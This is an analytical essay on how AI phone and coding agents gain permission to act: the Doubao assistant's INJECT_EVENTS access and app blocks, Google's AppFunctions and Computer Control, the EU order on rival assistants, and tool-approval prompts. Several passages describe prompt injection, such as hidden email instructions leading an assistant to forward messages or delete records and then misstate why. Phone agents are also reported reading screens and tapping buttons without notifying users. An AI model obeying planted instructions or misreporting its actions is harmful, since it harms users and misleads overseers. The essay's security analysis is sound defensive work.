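ByteDance released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on 1 December 2025. The assistant ran on ZTE's Nubia M153, which cost 3,499 yuan (about $495) and went on sale in small numbers, mainly for developers and other professionals. The phone's owner could ask the assistant to compare prices, book a ticket or reply to a message, and it would open the apps it needed and tap through them as a person would.

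Li, Lv and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*, report that the phone gave the assistant a permission called `INJECT_EVENTS`. An app with this permission can send its own key presses and touches to other apps. Android's description of the permission, reproduced in WebTranslateIt's *permdesc_injectEvents*, warns that malicious apps may use it to take over the phone. OmniROM's *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission*, a record of a change to Android's code, calls it a signature permission and says that the system and the shell hold it. The shell is the command line that engineers use from a connected computer.

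An agent also has to see the screen, and capturing it silently takes permissions other than `INJECT_EVENTS`, such as `READ_FRAME_BUFFER`. The experts Li and colleagues consulted thought `INJECT_EVENTS` covered this too, but Android's description of it mentions only input. Up to Android 9, any privileged app could get the screen-capture permissions. Since Android 10, only apps that qualify by signature can, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Restricted screen reading*.

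Android would not normally have let the assistant operate other apps or silently capture their screens if ZTE had only preinstalled it with ByteDance's own signature. ZTE therefore probably signed at least part of the assistant with its platform key, although it could also have loosened the permissions' definitions in its own version of Android.

Chongqing Shangbao's *AI手机一上线，大厂集体“掀桌子* (2025), a Chinese newspaper report, says ZTE passed its own system permissions to ByteDance. Qi Yingnan, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told the newspaper that ZTE developed the underlying operating system and ByteDance developed the software that users see. New owners logged in with a Doubao account instead of one from the phone's maker. One of Li and colleagues' experts described the assistant as "configured as if it were part of the operating system".

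The arrangement resembles phone makers' signing of copies of Adups' updater, except that ByteDance's role was public. ByteDance said it had no plans to make phones and was talking to several other manufacturers. As Guan (2025) explains in *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant*, the assistant needs a phone maker's authorisation, so each manufacturer would have to decide whether to give ByteDance the same access.

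### Why other apps blocked it

Within days, owners of the phone reported trouble with other apps. WeChat, which people in China use for messaging, payments and much else, logged them out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. The apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told them to turn off the assistant before continuing. According to Tech Edition's *ByteDance faces growing resistance as Chinese apps block its AI-driven smartphone* (2025), the payment service Alipay, the shopping apps Taobao and Pinduoduo, and the food delivery service Ele.me also restricted the assistant.

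Some apps were stricter than others. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* reports that Taobao and other Alibaba apps refused logins even when the owner opened them by hand. But Tech Edition describes an early buyer who could still log in to apps himself, and whose accounts were restricted only after the assistant tried to control the apps.

WeChat denied taking any deliberate action and suggested that the assistant had triggered WeChat's security controls. This is plausible, since such controls are often designed to detect automated behaviour.

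Sacks (2026) writes in *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A bank normally treats a tap on "confirm" in a logged-in app as the customer's instruction. If an agent can produce the same tap, the bank no longer knows whether the customer wanted the payment or the agent made a mistake. The bank also has no say in which agents can do this, because Android checks `INJECT_EVENTS` against the phone maker's certificate, without input from the app that receives the tap.

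The app companies also had commercial reasons. Zhou Jingping of the security firm Knownsec told Li and colleagues that internet companies consider user data vital to their business and don't want outsiders to have such powerful access to it. An agent also lets people use an app without looking at its advertisements. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, thought agents and apps could coexist if the agents' makers paid for access or shared their revenue. He was surprised that ZTE had granted the access without the app developers' consent.

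It is hard to tell how much each reason counted. The assistant kept working with Douyin, ByteDance's own video app, which fits the commercial explanation. But it also still worked with Meituan's food delivery app, and Meituan presumably had as much business to lose as Ele.me.

On the day the phone was released, a Chinese standards committee published guidelines that forbid agents from imitating a user to get past another app's verification. The committee wanted a system of dual authorisation but expected it to take time to build. Mayrhofer and colleagues' principle of multi-party consent supports the same approach. ZTE had agreed for the platform, and ByteDance said the user had agreed too, but nobody had asked the developers of the apps that the assistant operated.

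### What ByteDance promised and what it limited

ByteDance replied that the assistant involved no hacking. It acknowledged that `INJECT_EVENTS` was a system-level permission but said the assistant used it only with the user's explicit consent. It also said that the assistant would not make payments or confirm the user's identity, and that ByteDance would not keep screen content in the cloud or train its models on it. According to BestHub, a site for software developers, ByteDance also claimed that it logged every action and let the user interrupt.

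Some legal opinion supported ByteDance. China Daily (2025) reports that Liu Xiaochun, a law professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that an agent lawfully expresses the user's wishes when it has explicit authorisation and follows the rules on personal information.

But Android did not enforce the consent that ByteDance described. Once an app holds `INJECT_EVENTS`, Android delivers its taps without checking whether the user approved them. If ByteDance's software had a bug, or the company changed its policy, the assistant could keep tapping without the user's agreement. And the user's consent doesn't settle whether a bank has to accept an agent as its customer.

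Sacks describes a viral video, since removed, that cast doubt on the privacy promises. In it, an owner found their bank balance displayed on other devices logged in to Doubao. If the video was genuine, the balance had left the phone. That doesn't prove ByteDance stored pictures of the screen, because the assistant might have sent the figure as part of a conversation.

On 5 December, ByteDance announced that it was restricting the assistant's automatic collection of points and rewards, tightening its limits on financial apps and suspending the assistant in some competitive games. Tech Edition instead reported that ByteDance completely suspended the assistant's interactions with financial apps and also removed its ability to control WeChat. ByteDance also called for clearer rules and objected to any blanket ban that denied users the right to use AI.

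ByteDance's software imposed these limits, and nothing suggests that ZTE changed the permission. `INJECT_EVENTS` does not specify which apps its holder may control, so Android could not have enforced an exception for banking apps through the permission alone.

Agents without such a permission have used Android's accessibility services, which exist to help people with disabilities operate a phone. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones whose AI agents used these services to read private screen content and tap buttons without notifying the user. Some phones turned the access off after a task, but others turned it on to order a ride and left it on.

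### How an app offers functions to an agent

In February 2026, Google's *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) described to developers two ways for agents to use apps. The first, AppFunctions, lets an app offer particular functions that an agent can use without seeing or touching the screen. The second, named Computer Control in Android's code, lets an agent operate apps through their ordinary screens.

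The fitness company could use AppFunctions to add a function called `listRuns` to its tracker. A user could then ask Gemini, Google's AI assistant, how far they ran last week, and get an answer without opening the tracker. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, this works in four steps:

1. The developer marks the function in the tracker's code and describes what it does.
2. Google's software library turns this into a file, which Android uses to index the function.
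3. The agent finds `listRuns` in the index and requests it with the right dates.
4. Android checks the agent's access, runs the function in the tracker and returns the result.

Google compares AppFunctions to the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to tools. Its tools often run on a server, whereas AppFunctions run on the phone.

The agent never contacts the tracker directly. Only the system can connect to the part of the tracker that runs its functions, so a stranger's app can't send it a request the way one could to the reset app on the Epic 4G. In March 2026, a developer called utzcoz analysed Android's source code and found that Android also gives the tracker the agent's package name and signing information. The tracker can therefore refuse an agent that its developer doesn't trust.

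Still, the tracker can't use these details to find out whether the user wanted the running records or someone else tricked the agent into fetching them.

In McCullough's main example, the owner of a Samsung Galaxy S26 asks Gemini for pictures of their cat, and Gemini gets them from Samsung's Gallery app. He also mentions calendars, notes and task lists on phones from several makers. But in May 2026 Google still described Gemini's connection to AppFunctions as a private preview for trusted testers, with only a few apps and agents able to use the whole system. The working examples presumably came from the small group of developers Google had chosen to work with.

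### Three protection levels for one permission

An agent needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission to find and run functions in other apps. Published accounts differ on its protection level because Google has changed it at least twice.

In the first Android 16 preview, released in November 2024, the permission's protection level was `internal|role`. Android Authority's *Android 16 could give Gemini the power over apps Assistant never got* (2024) explains that only a system app with the assistant role could get the permission, which on many phones meant the Google app. A second permission, `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_TRUSTED`, went to a system component called Android System Intelligence. An app could choose to accept requests only from holders of this second permission.

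Adesina then changed the level to `internal|privileged` in *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*. An agent now had to be a privileged preinstalled app, but no longer had to be the phone's assistant. Android 16's public release seems to have used this level.

The third level is `normal`. The e Foundation's copy of the code contains both this definition and the previous one, and a feature flag (a switch in the code) determines which one applies. If the flag is off, the permission is `internal|privileged`. If it is on, any app can hold the permission, but it must also be on the device's list of approved agents, and the user can approve or refuse its access.

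For Android 17, the evidence favours the `normal` protection level but isn't conclusive. utzcoz gives both that level and the approved list. Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026) shows that API level 37.2, part of the Android 17 series, added a property for user control. An app uses this property to declare whether it supports such control when an agent calls its functions, according to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*.

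But in April 2026, Android Developers still described agents as "trusted, system-privileged applications", which fits the older level better. None of these pages names the release in which Google turned on the flag. Two phones with the same version of Android could also differ if their makers set the flag differently.

In practice, the change to `normal` moves the decision from the permission to the list and the user. An agent also no longer has to come with the phone. Under `internal|privileged`, an agent downloaded from a store could never qualify, however much its user trusted it.

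### The list of approved agents

Each entry on the list consists of a package name and a certificate. An entry for an invented assistant would look roughly like this:

```
com.example.assistant:9f2c41d07be6...
```

An agent on this list may be a downloaded app, unlike an app on the privileged allowlist, so Android also has to check its certificate. Otherwise, anyone could gain the same access by giving their app the same name. The entry is narrower than a known-signer rule because it doesn't cover the developer's other apps.

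According to utzcoz, Android builds its list of allowed agents from three sources. The code contains one entry, for the shell. Engineers can use a connected computer to add others for testing. The rest come from a setting that can change without a new system image, and Android saves a copy of that setting on the phone.

On phones with Google's services, Google presumably controls this setting. If so, it can approve an agent on another company's phones without waiting for that company to release new firmware, as device-management vendors had to after Android 15. Google could also remove an agent whose signing key had leaked, which would be a quicker remedy than anyone had for the platform keys that leaked in 2022.

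### What the user can grant, and what Android records

An approved agent still needs access to each app separately. Android records the decisions for each pair of agent and target app, and applies them in this order:

```
if the user has decided:           follow the user's decision
else if someone else has decided:  follow that decision
else:                              allow only if there is a pre-grant
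```

The second line covers decisions made from a connected computer or by the administrator of a company phone. A pre-grant is an entry in an XML file on the system image that gives an agent access to an app from the start. A phone maker could use one to let its assistant read the phone's calendar without showing the user a dialog.

The fitness company's customer could not stop its insurance app from reading running data through a signature permission. With an AppFunctions pre-grant, the user can override the default by refusing the agent access. But the user must first know about the pre-grant, which is designed to give the agent access without asking them.

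The grant lets one agent app operate one other app, and isn't limited to a particular function. If the tracker also offered a function called `deleteRun`, a user who let an agent read the records would apparently also let it delete them. The tracker's developer could switch `deleteRun` off for everyone, or have the tracker refuse that agent. The property that Google added in API level 37.2 may lead to finer control, since it concerns the moment when an agent calls a function.

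On company-managed phones, Android checks the company's policy before the agent's access, so an administrator can block calls to AppFunctions that the employee would have allowed.

Android keeps a history of the calls for seven days. For each call, it records the agent, the target app, the time and the duration. It also records whether the user requested the call, it was scheduled, or there was another reason, and can include a link to the conversation in which the call began.

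The columns utzcoz lists don't include the function's name. Someone whose running records had disappeared could see that an agent had used the tracker on Tuesday morning, but this history alone would not show whether the agent had read or deleted them. The stated reason for a call is also weak evidence, because the agent supplies it as part of the request. If a malicious message had tricked the agent into deleting the records, the agent might mistakenly report that the user had asked for it.

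### Computer Control

Most apps don't offer functions to agents yet, so Google also lets an agent operate them through their screens. With Computer Control, Android opens the apps on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software, where the agent can take screenshots, tap, swipe and enter text. The owner can keep using the phone, watch the agent in a live view, or take over.

Google began with a preview for Gemini on the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. It covered selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and South Korea. Developers did not have to change their apps to take part.

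An agent needs the `ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL` permission. Its protection level is `internal|knownSigner`, so only apps signed with a certificate listed in the permission's definition qualify. If ZTE used this design unchanged, signing ByteDance's assistant with ZTE's platform key would not be enough. ZTE would have to add ByteDance's certificate to the definition, which it could do in its own build.

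An eligible agent can't start working immediately. utzcoz describes the steps:

1. The agent requests a session and names the apps it wants to use.
2. Unless the user has already given lasting permission, Android shows a dialog with the choices "Allow", "Don't Allow" and "Always Allow".
3. Android checks that the phone is unlocked and that fewer than five sessions are running.
4. Android creates the virtual display, together with a virtual keyboard and touchscreen, and the agent begins.

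"Allow" covers one session. If the user taps "Always Allow", Android stores the answer and skips the dialog in future. According to utzcoz, the stored answer applies to the agent as a whole, so an agent given "Always Allow" while ordering a pizza could later start a session with the user's banking app without a new dialog, unless the agent's maker prevented it. This permission is much broader than in AppFunctions, where access to one app doesn't give the agent access to another.

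During a session, Android's strict mode allows only apps that the agent has named to open on the virtual display. An agent that named a grocery app could not open the user's email, for example. An older mode allows nearly any app. Both modes block the permission screen, where the user decides which apps may use the camera, location and so on. Otherwise, an agent could tap "Allow" on a request meant for the user, and the response would no longer reflect what the user wanted.

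Android also tries to stop other apps from tricking the user into agreeing. The consent dialog filters touches so an app can't cover it with a harmless-looking button and pass the tap through. The dialog also treats the agent's name as plain text, so a developer can't use the name to add formatting to the dialog.

Separate feature flags control the consent dialog and strict mode, so a phone with Computer Control doesn't necessarily have both protections. utzcoz's analysis shows what the code can do, but it doesn't establish which flags were on in the preview phones.

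McCullough says Gemini is designed to alert the user before sensitive steps such as a purchase. He describes this as a feature of Gemini, and utzcoz's account of Android's checks includes no special test for purchases. So the user probably has to rely on the agent's maker for this protection, as with ByteDance's promise not to make payments. If another agent qualified for Computer Control, its users would need its developer to promise the same alerts.

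Android tracks which apps an agent is operating and reports them to the phone's home screen app, which can mark those apps to help the owner notice a session in progress. utzcoz describes no stored history like the one for AppFunctions, though the agent's maker may keep its own. utzcoz also found no way for companies to set a policy for Computer Control, even though an agent can see much more through screenshots than through a single function.

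### The three designs compared

The table compares the Doubao phone with Google's two designs. The AppFunctions entries are based on the newer rules, which include the list of approved agents. The Computer Control entries apply when the consent dialog and strict mode are on.

| | Doubao on the Nubia M153 | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents are eligible? | The one that ZTE built into its system | Those on the list, by package name and certificate | Apps with a certificate named in the permission |
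| Does Android ask the user? | No, though ByteDance says its assistant does | For each agent and target app, unless there is a pre-grant | For each session, until the user taps "Always Allow" |
| Does the target app's developer have to agree? | No | Yes, by offering functions | No |
| How far does the grant reach? | Input to any app | Enabled functions in the target app | The screens of the apps named for the session |
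| What is recorded? | Every action, according to ByteDance | Agent, app, time and stated reason, for seven days | The apps in use during the session |

AppFunctions comes closest to the dual authorisation that the Chinese committee wanted. A bank could offer a function for checking a balance but none for making a payment, and an agent using AppFunctions could not get around that choice. However, the agent can do only what developers have planned for, and a company like Tencent, which owns WeChat, might offer no functions.

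Computer Control works without the app developer's help, so it could cause the same dispute as the Doubao phone did. Google has reduced the risk for now by starting with a few apps. The agent's taps still come from software, and a bank whose app isn't among them would have the same reasons to object as the banks in China did.

Google's designs also don't prevent another phone maker from copying ZTE, because the maker still holds the platform key and can use it to give an agent `INJECT_EVENTS`. Google usually influences phone makers through certification, but certification matters much less in China, where the government blocks Google's services and phone makers supply their own app stores and other replacements.

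## May a platform owner keep these powers for its own AI assistant?

Google currently reserves Computer Control for its own services, such as Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, ordered Google to stop. By August 2027, Google must let other companies' assistants use this and ten other Android features in the EU as effectively as its own services can. Google may still set safety requirements for the most sensitive features, but can't refuse an assistant just because another company made it.

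### What Google has to share

The order is based on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this requires for AI assistants on Android.

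The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google gives Gemini deep access to Android while withholding many of the same features from assistants that users install themselves. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. The Next Web's *The EU is about to tell Google that Gemini cannot have Android* explains that someone who downloads ChatGPT or Claude gets an app, while Gemini is part of the operating system, so it can respond to a spoken phrase, read the screen and work with other apps.

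The table lists the 11 features. For five of them, Google may admit only assistants that have passed a certification process.

| Feature | What another company's assistant can do with it | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
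| Centralised access to apps' data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on the screen, location and so on | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Use functions that apps offer, through AppFunctions | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps through their screens, through Computer Control | Yes |
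| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models that come with Android | No |
| On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must offer all this free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers, and can't leave the work to those manufacturers. It may not make other assistants harder to set up than its own. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, other assistants must get it at the same time.

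Google also can't limit access to the user's default assistant. Beebom reports that Android opens AppSearch, its index of app data on the phone, only to the default assistant. Without that restriction, someone could use one assistant for messages and another for travel.

### Consent and certification

The user decides which assistants to install and which features each may use. For the five sensitive features, Google may add conditions about privacy, security and device integrity. The conditions must be objective and the same for every applicant, and Google can't attach commercial terms. Google and independent organisations will certify assistants.

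Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, describes some of the conditions Google may set. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for checking how well the assistant resists them.

Google may also require "advanced reasoning capabilities", which is strange for a safety test. An assistant that did one job by fixed rules would be easier to check than Gemini but might not qualify. The separate application process for services other than AI assistants might suit such a program.

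The Commission has set these deadlines:

- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms for certification, so that other companies and the Commission can comment.
- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and start accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks.
- By 1 August 2027, the features must be available. Google has to include them in Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028, several assistants must be able to listen for their own phrases at once. This is due in Android 19.

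Android will still need a way to recognise a certified assistant, and the Commission leaves the technical design to Google. Google could keep its existing lists of approved certificates and add each assistant that passes an assessment. Android would still use signatures to identify assistants, but the assessment would determine which ones Google listed.

### The case against reserving features for the vendor

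The fitness company also reserves `READ_RUNS` for its own apps, and nobody thinks it should have to share it with competitors. But a runner who dislikes the company's coaching app can switch to another tracker fairly easily, whereas a phone owner who prefers another assistant to Gemini can't easily replace Android.

If only Google's assistant, Gemini, can operate other apps, it has an advantage even over a competitor with a better model. Wolters Kluwer points out that an assistant needs to be easy to start, know what the user is doing, take actions and run reliably. Google could make competition unrealistic by denying rivals any one of these.

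Google argues that competition already works. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who lead Android's security and privacy work, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Phone makers can also build partners' assistants more deeply into their devices after vetting them.

The popularity of these apps shows that a chatbot can succeed inside Android's sandbox, but not that an assistant can order dinner from there. The partnerships offer deeper access, but a competitor has to persuade one manufacturer after another, as ByteDance set out to do, and outside China most of those manufacturers depend on Google's certification.

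Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) doubts that the major assistants will use the new access. To comply with the DMA, Apple built a complex set of interfaces for other companies' browser engines, but no such engine exists for iOS because the EU market is too small to justify building one. Supporting Android's features should take less work than building a browser engine, so the comparison may be too pessimistic. But companies will still have to decide whether features available only in the EU are worth the effort.

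The Commission rejected vendor identity as a test in an earlier DMA decision about Apple. It held that a gatekeeper can't justify restrictions "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper", reasoning that nobody outside the gatekeeper can verify whom it trusts.

Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction between that decision and the new one, which lets Google assess a developer's reputability. The two decisions conflict less than this suggests, because published criteria are easier to challenge than a bare claim of distrust. Still, "adequately hardened" has no agreed measure, and Google could use a vague criterion to delay a competitor. Outsiders will also find such a delay harder to detect, because the Commission dropped its draft requirement that Google supply public versions of most of its progress reports when they were due.

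### Google's security objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that outside developers "do not have the same incentives" to protect people's phones. They are particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in text it reads. For example, instructions hidden in an email could cause an assistant to forward the user's other messages. The more access the assistant has, the more damage this can do.

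This is a serious risk, but Gemini reads emails and web pages too, so it is a reason to test every agent before giving it these powers. The Commission has partly accepted that by allowing certification. Vetting remains for the five restricted features, under published conditions, although Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told Fortune (2026) that the rules could remove safeguards such as the vetting of third-party assistants.

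Google's objection about ambient data is stronger. Google can't require certification for this feature, and Kleidermacher and Liderman warn against giving "any unvetted app continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens". According to the Commission, other apps will face the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google's own services, so their access need not be hidden unless Google's is.

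It is odd to restrict context-aware intelligence, which can use the contents of the screen, but leave live screen input unrestricted. An assistant that failed certification might still be able to watch the screen. Google would also relax the limits on silent screen capture that it tightened in Android 10.

Google also says that users must have a way to bypass certification and grant even screen automation to any app. The Commission's explanation doesn't clearly state this, though it says users will "always be able to explicitly consent" to any feature for the assistants they install. If Google is right, a scammer on the phone could talk someone into approving an uncertified assistant. Google's developer verification programme has a similar exception for unregistered apps, but those apps stay in their sandboxes. An app with screen automation could operate the victim's other apps.

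Google also complains that outside certifiers could approve assistants "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". But according to Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could immediately harm users. Google may mean only that it can't review each approval in advance, but that is a much smaller problem than having no oversight.

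Finally, Kleidermacher and Liderman say that security standards for AI agents are at an early stage. The European standards body ETSI published basic security requirements for AI systems in December 2025, but Google thinks they don't yet address the risks specific to agents. Certifiers would therefore have to develop reliable tests by May 2027.

The European Commission's answers are fairly general. In *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), it promises "robust safeguards" and relies on existing EU law, including data protection rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires digital products to be secure by design. These laws make developers responsible for their assistants, but they don't specify how a certifier should measure resistance to prompt injection.

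### What competitors and security experts said

The European Commission consulted other companies and the public on its draft between 27 April and 13 May 2026. It does not publish the responses, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, so the public can compare what assistant developers and phone makers told it only where they released their own submissions.

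Apple took Google's side. Apple (2026) warned of accidental audio recording, risks from access to data and conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. MacRumors' *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (2026) quotes Apple using the phrase "open and unfettered access" to describe the draft. Apple's support is notable because it competes with Google, but it had its own reasons for wanting a narrow decision, since it also has to comply with the DMA and has asked the EU to scrap the law.

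Twelve outside experts signed Kleidermacher and Liderman's article. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ and TrustCB. These companies might earn money from certification, which gives them an interest in demanding tests, but they have less reason than Google to keep competitors out. The signatories support closer consultation with security specialists, but signing the article didn't require them to endorse keeping the features for Gemini. Jose Ruiz of Applus+ says it is possible to achieve both competition and cybersecurity.

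David Rogers, head of the security company Copper Horse, called the draft "dangerous for the security of every citizen of this world". The Commission later added the certification process for the five restricted features, so his criticism may not apply to the final version.

Ashwini Rao of the security company Eydle wants the rules to take account of how much access an agent has, which data it can see and what it can do. She also warns that people will stop reading consent requests if an agent keeps asking during a long task. Google's "Always Allow" option avoids the repeated requests by giving an agent lasting permission, so Google faces the same difficulty with Gemini.

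*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing on the proceedings by the think tank EPICENTER, suggested certification before the Commission adopted it. Under the briefing's proposal, any assistant would get ordinary app-level access, but deep system access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. Approval would then have depended on a common EU law rather than on terms written by the applicant's main competitor.

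### Which assistants each test would let through

A clear advantage of a same-vendor rule is that it keeps out dishonest outside developers without having to detect their dishonesty, as a certifier must. Videostrong got backdoored TV boxes through Google's certification, and Keenadu stayed inactive for longer than the four weeks the certifiers will have. An assistant may be harder still to assess, because its developer can change the model on a server without updating the app on the phone.

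The rule also limits how many apps have these powers. Even if every certified developer is honest, each additional assistant is another program that an attacker can try to manipulate. When someone finds a flaw in Gemini, Google can change both Gemini and Android. If the flaw is in another company's assistant, Google can change Android or suspend the assistant, but it has to wait for the developer to fix the flaw.

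A same-vendor rule doesn't prevent carelessness by the vendor. For example, Samsung's reset app on the Epic 4G accepted requests from any app, and a certifier who tested for this might have found the problem. A certifier could similarly test an assistant by planting instructions in emails and checking whether it followed them.

However, the Commission describes the eligibility conditions as limits on third parties, and its explanation doesn't require Gemini to pass the same assessment. Google presumably tests Gemini itself, but users and competitors can't check the result. Having the independent certifiers assess Gemini too would fix this, and would also discourage Google from setting conditions that its own assistant couldn't meet.

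Google would rather have phone makers vet their partners, but that approach has a mixed record. Makers approved the Adups updater, and Google put the Showcase app on Pixel phones itself, then disowned the flaw in it. That doesn't fit well with the "direct accountability" that Kleidermacher and Liderman claim for Google and device makers. Certifiers can make the same mistakes, but under the DMA they must at least work from published criteria.

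Neither test protects against a stolen signing key. A thief who had one could pass off a fake version of a certified assistant, or of Gemini, as the real one. Google would need to suspend a compromised assistant quickly, so it makes sense for it to have that power, but the power is also risky because Google competes with the assistants it could suspend. Wolters Kluwer notes that Google's Play Protect has wrongly flagged apps before, and that the measures don't specify how strong the evidence for a suspension must be.

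### Apple's choice and Google's appeal

Apple responded to the same law by not offering its new Siri AI in the EU when iOS 27 launched. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* reports that Apple had proposed a "Trusted System Agent" that would let other assistants use Siri AI's capabilities. Apple says regulators rejected all its proposals, but the Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption.

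Apple has no advantage to share with competing assistants while it withholds Siri AI in the EU, but its customers there go without the feature. Google has already released Gemini to Android users in the EU, but competing assistants won't have equal access until 2027.

Google also challenged the Android order, along with a separate order on sharing search data, at the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search engine rivals*. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android".

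Google asked the court to suspend an order while the case continues, but its spokesperson, explaining the request in CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up*, referred only to search data. The Android deadlines therefore seem to stand for now. *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), an early November analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, says the EU courts have so far declined to suspend any DMA requirement. The firm expects Google to argue that opening Android would expose users to malware and data leaks.

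The July proceedings could not lead to a fine, because they only specified what Google must do. If Google misses the deadlines, the Commission can open a separate case. Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* puts the maximum fine for breaking the DMA at 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated infringements.

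## When should an AI agent trust a tool because its own vendor made it?

An AI company that gives its agent a mail tool has to decide whether the agent may use it without asking the user. Android makes a similar decision for platform-signed apps by comparing certificates. An agent has good reason to skip some approval requests when its own vendor made the tool, but it can't tell from this who wrote the messages the tool retrieves or whether the user wanted a particular reply sent.

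### Tool calls and approval prompts

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act. To find an invoice, for example, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool, such as `search_mail`, and supplies the inputs. The host, the program that runs the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Understand tools in AI agents*, a Microsoft guide to the code editor VS Code, describes an agent that edits a file, runs a test and uses the output to decide whether it has finished.

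Before carrying out a tool call, the host can show an approval prompt that describes the call and lets the user allow or refuse it. The model can't waive the prompt. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the program enforces the permission rules, whatever instructions the model has received.

Some tools come with the host. Many others connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard to which Google compares AppFunctions. A developer runs an MCP server, on the user's computer or elsewhere, and the server gives the host a list of its tools. An entry for an invented mail tool might look like this:

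```json
{
  "name": "delete_message",
  "description": "Moves a message to the bin for 30 days",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "id": { "type": "string" } }
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false
  }
}
```

The annotations are the developer's claims about the tool. These two mean that it changes something but destroys nothing. If a developer leaves out the annotations, the host should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and interacts with the outside world.

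The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before using any tool. The 28 July edition, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. In practice, agents let many calls run because a default setting or an earlier approval allows them.

### Who may describe a tool

A host could use the annotations to decide when to ask, for example by skipping the prompt for read-only tools. But a dishonest developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

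The Model Context Protocol doesn't define a trusted server. When developers were discussing the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a host could use an annotation it couldn't trust. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much to trust it. Most hosts trust any server that has been installed, without distinguishing further.

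That is a low bar, because someone who installs a server usually hasn't investigated whether its developer is honest. The protocol also gives the host no equivalent of Android's certificate comparison. A server reports its own name, which need not be unique, and the specification advises hosts not to use it to tell servers apart. A host that wants to treat its vendor's tools differently therefore needs a better way to recognise them, such as a signature or the address it connects to.

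### What current agents do with their own tools

Judging by their documentation, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and VS Code do not exempt a tool from approval just because the vendor made it. Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without approval. In manual mode, it requires approval for other shell commands, even though Anthropic wrote the tool that runs them. VS Code similarly distinguishes read-only commands from risky ones such as `rm`, which deletes files.

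Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections its commands can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that, by default, Codex can edit files in the user's project but must ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network.

The vendor's identity still makes some difference. Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second model reviews calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of tools, including those for reading and searching files, that skip this review because they can't change anything. Calls to external tools go to the reviewing model unless the user has already allowed them. A third-party search tool may be equally harmless, but Anthropic knows what its own tool does and would have to rely on the other developer's description of theirs.

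Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation is cautious about the companies' own products. Anthropic's desktop app has a feature called Cowork, with its own tool for running shell commands. Banning Claude Code's shell tool entirely also bans Cowork's, but permission to run certain shell commands in Claude Code does not carry over to Cowork, even though Anthropic made both tools. OpenAI gives Codex web results from its own index but still tells users to treat them as untrusted.

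For third-party tools, Codex always asks the user before calling one whose developer has marked it destructive, even if the developer has also marked it read-only. This is sensible because a dishonest developer gains nothing by making a tool look more dangerous than it is, so the host can act on a warning from any developer.

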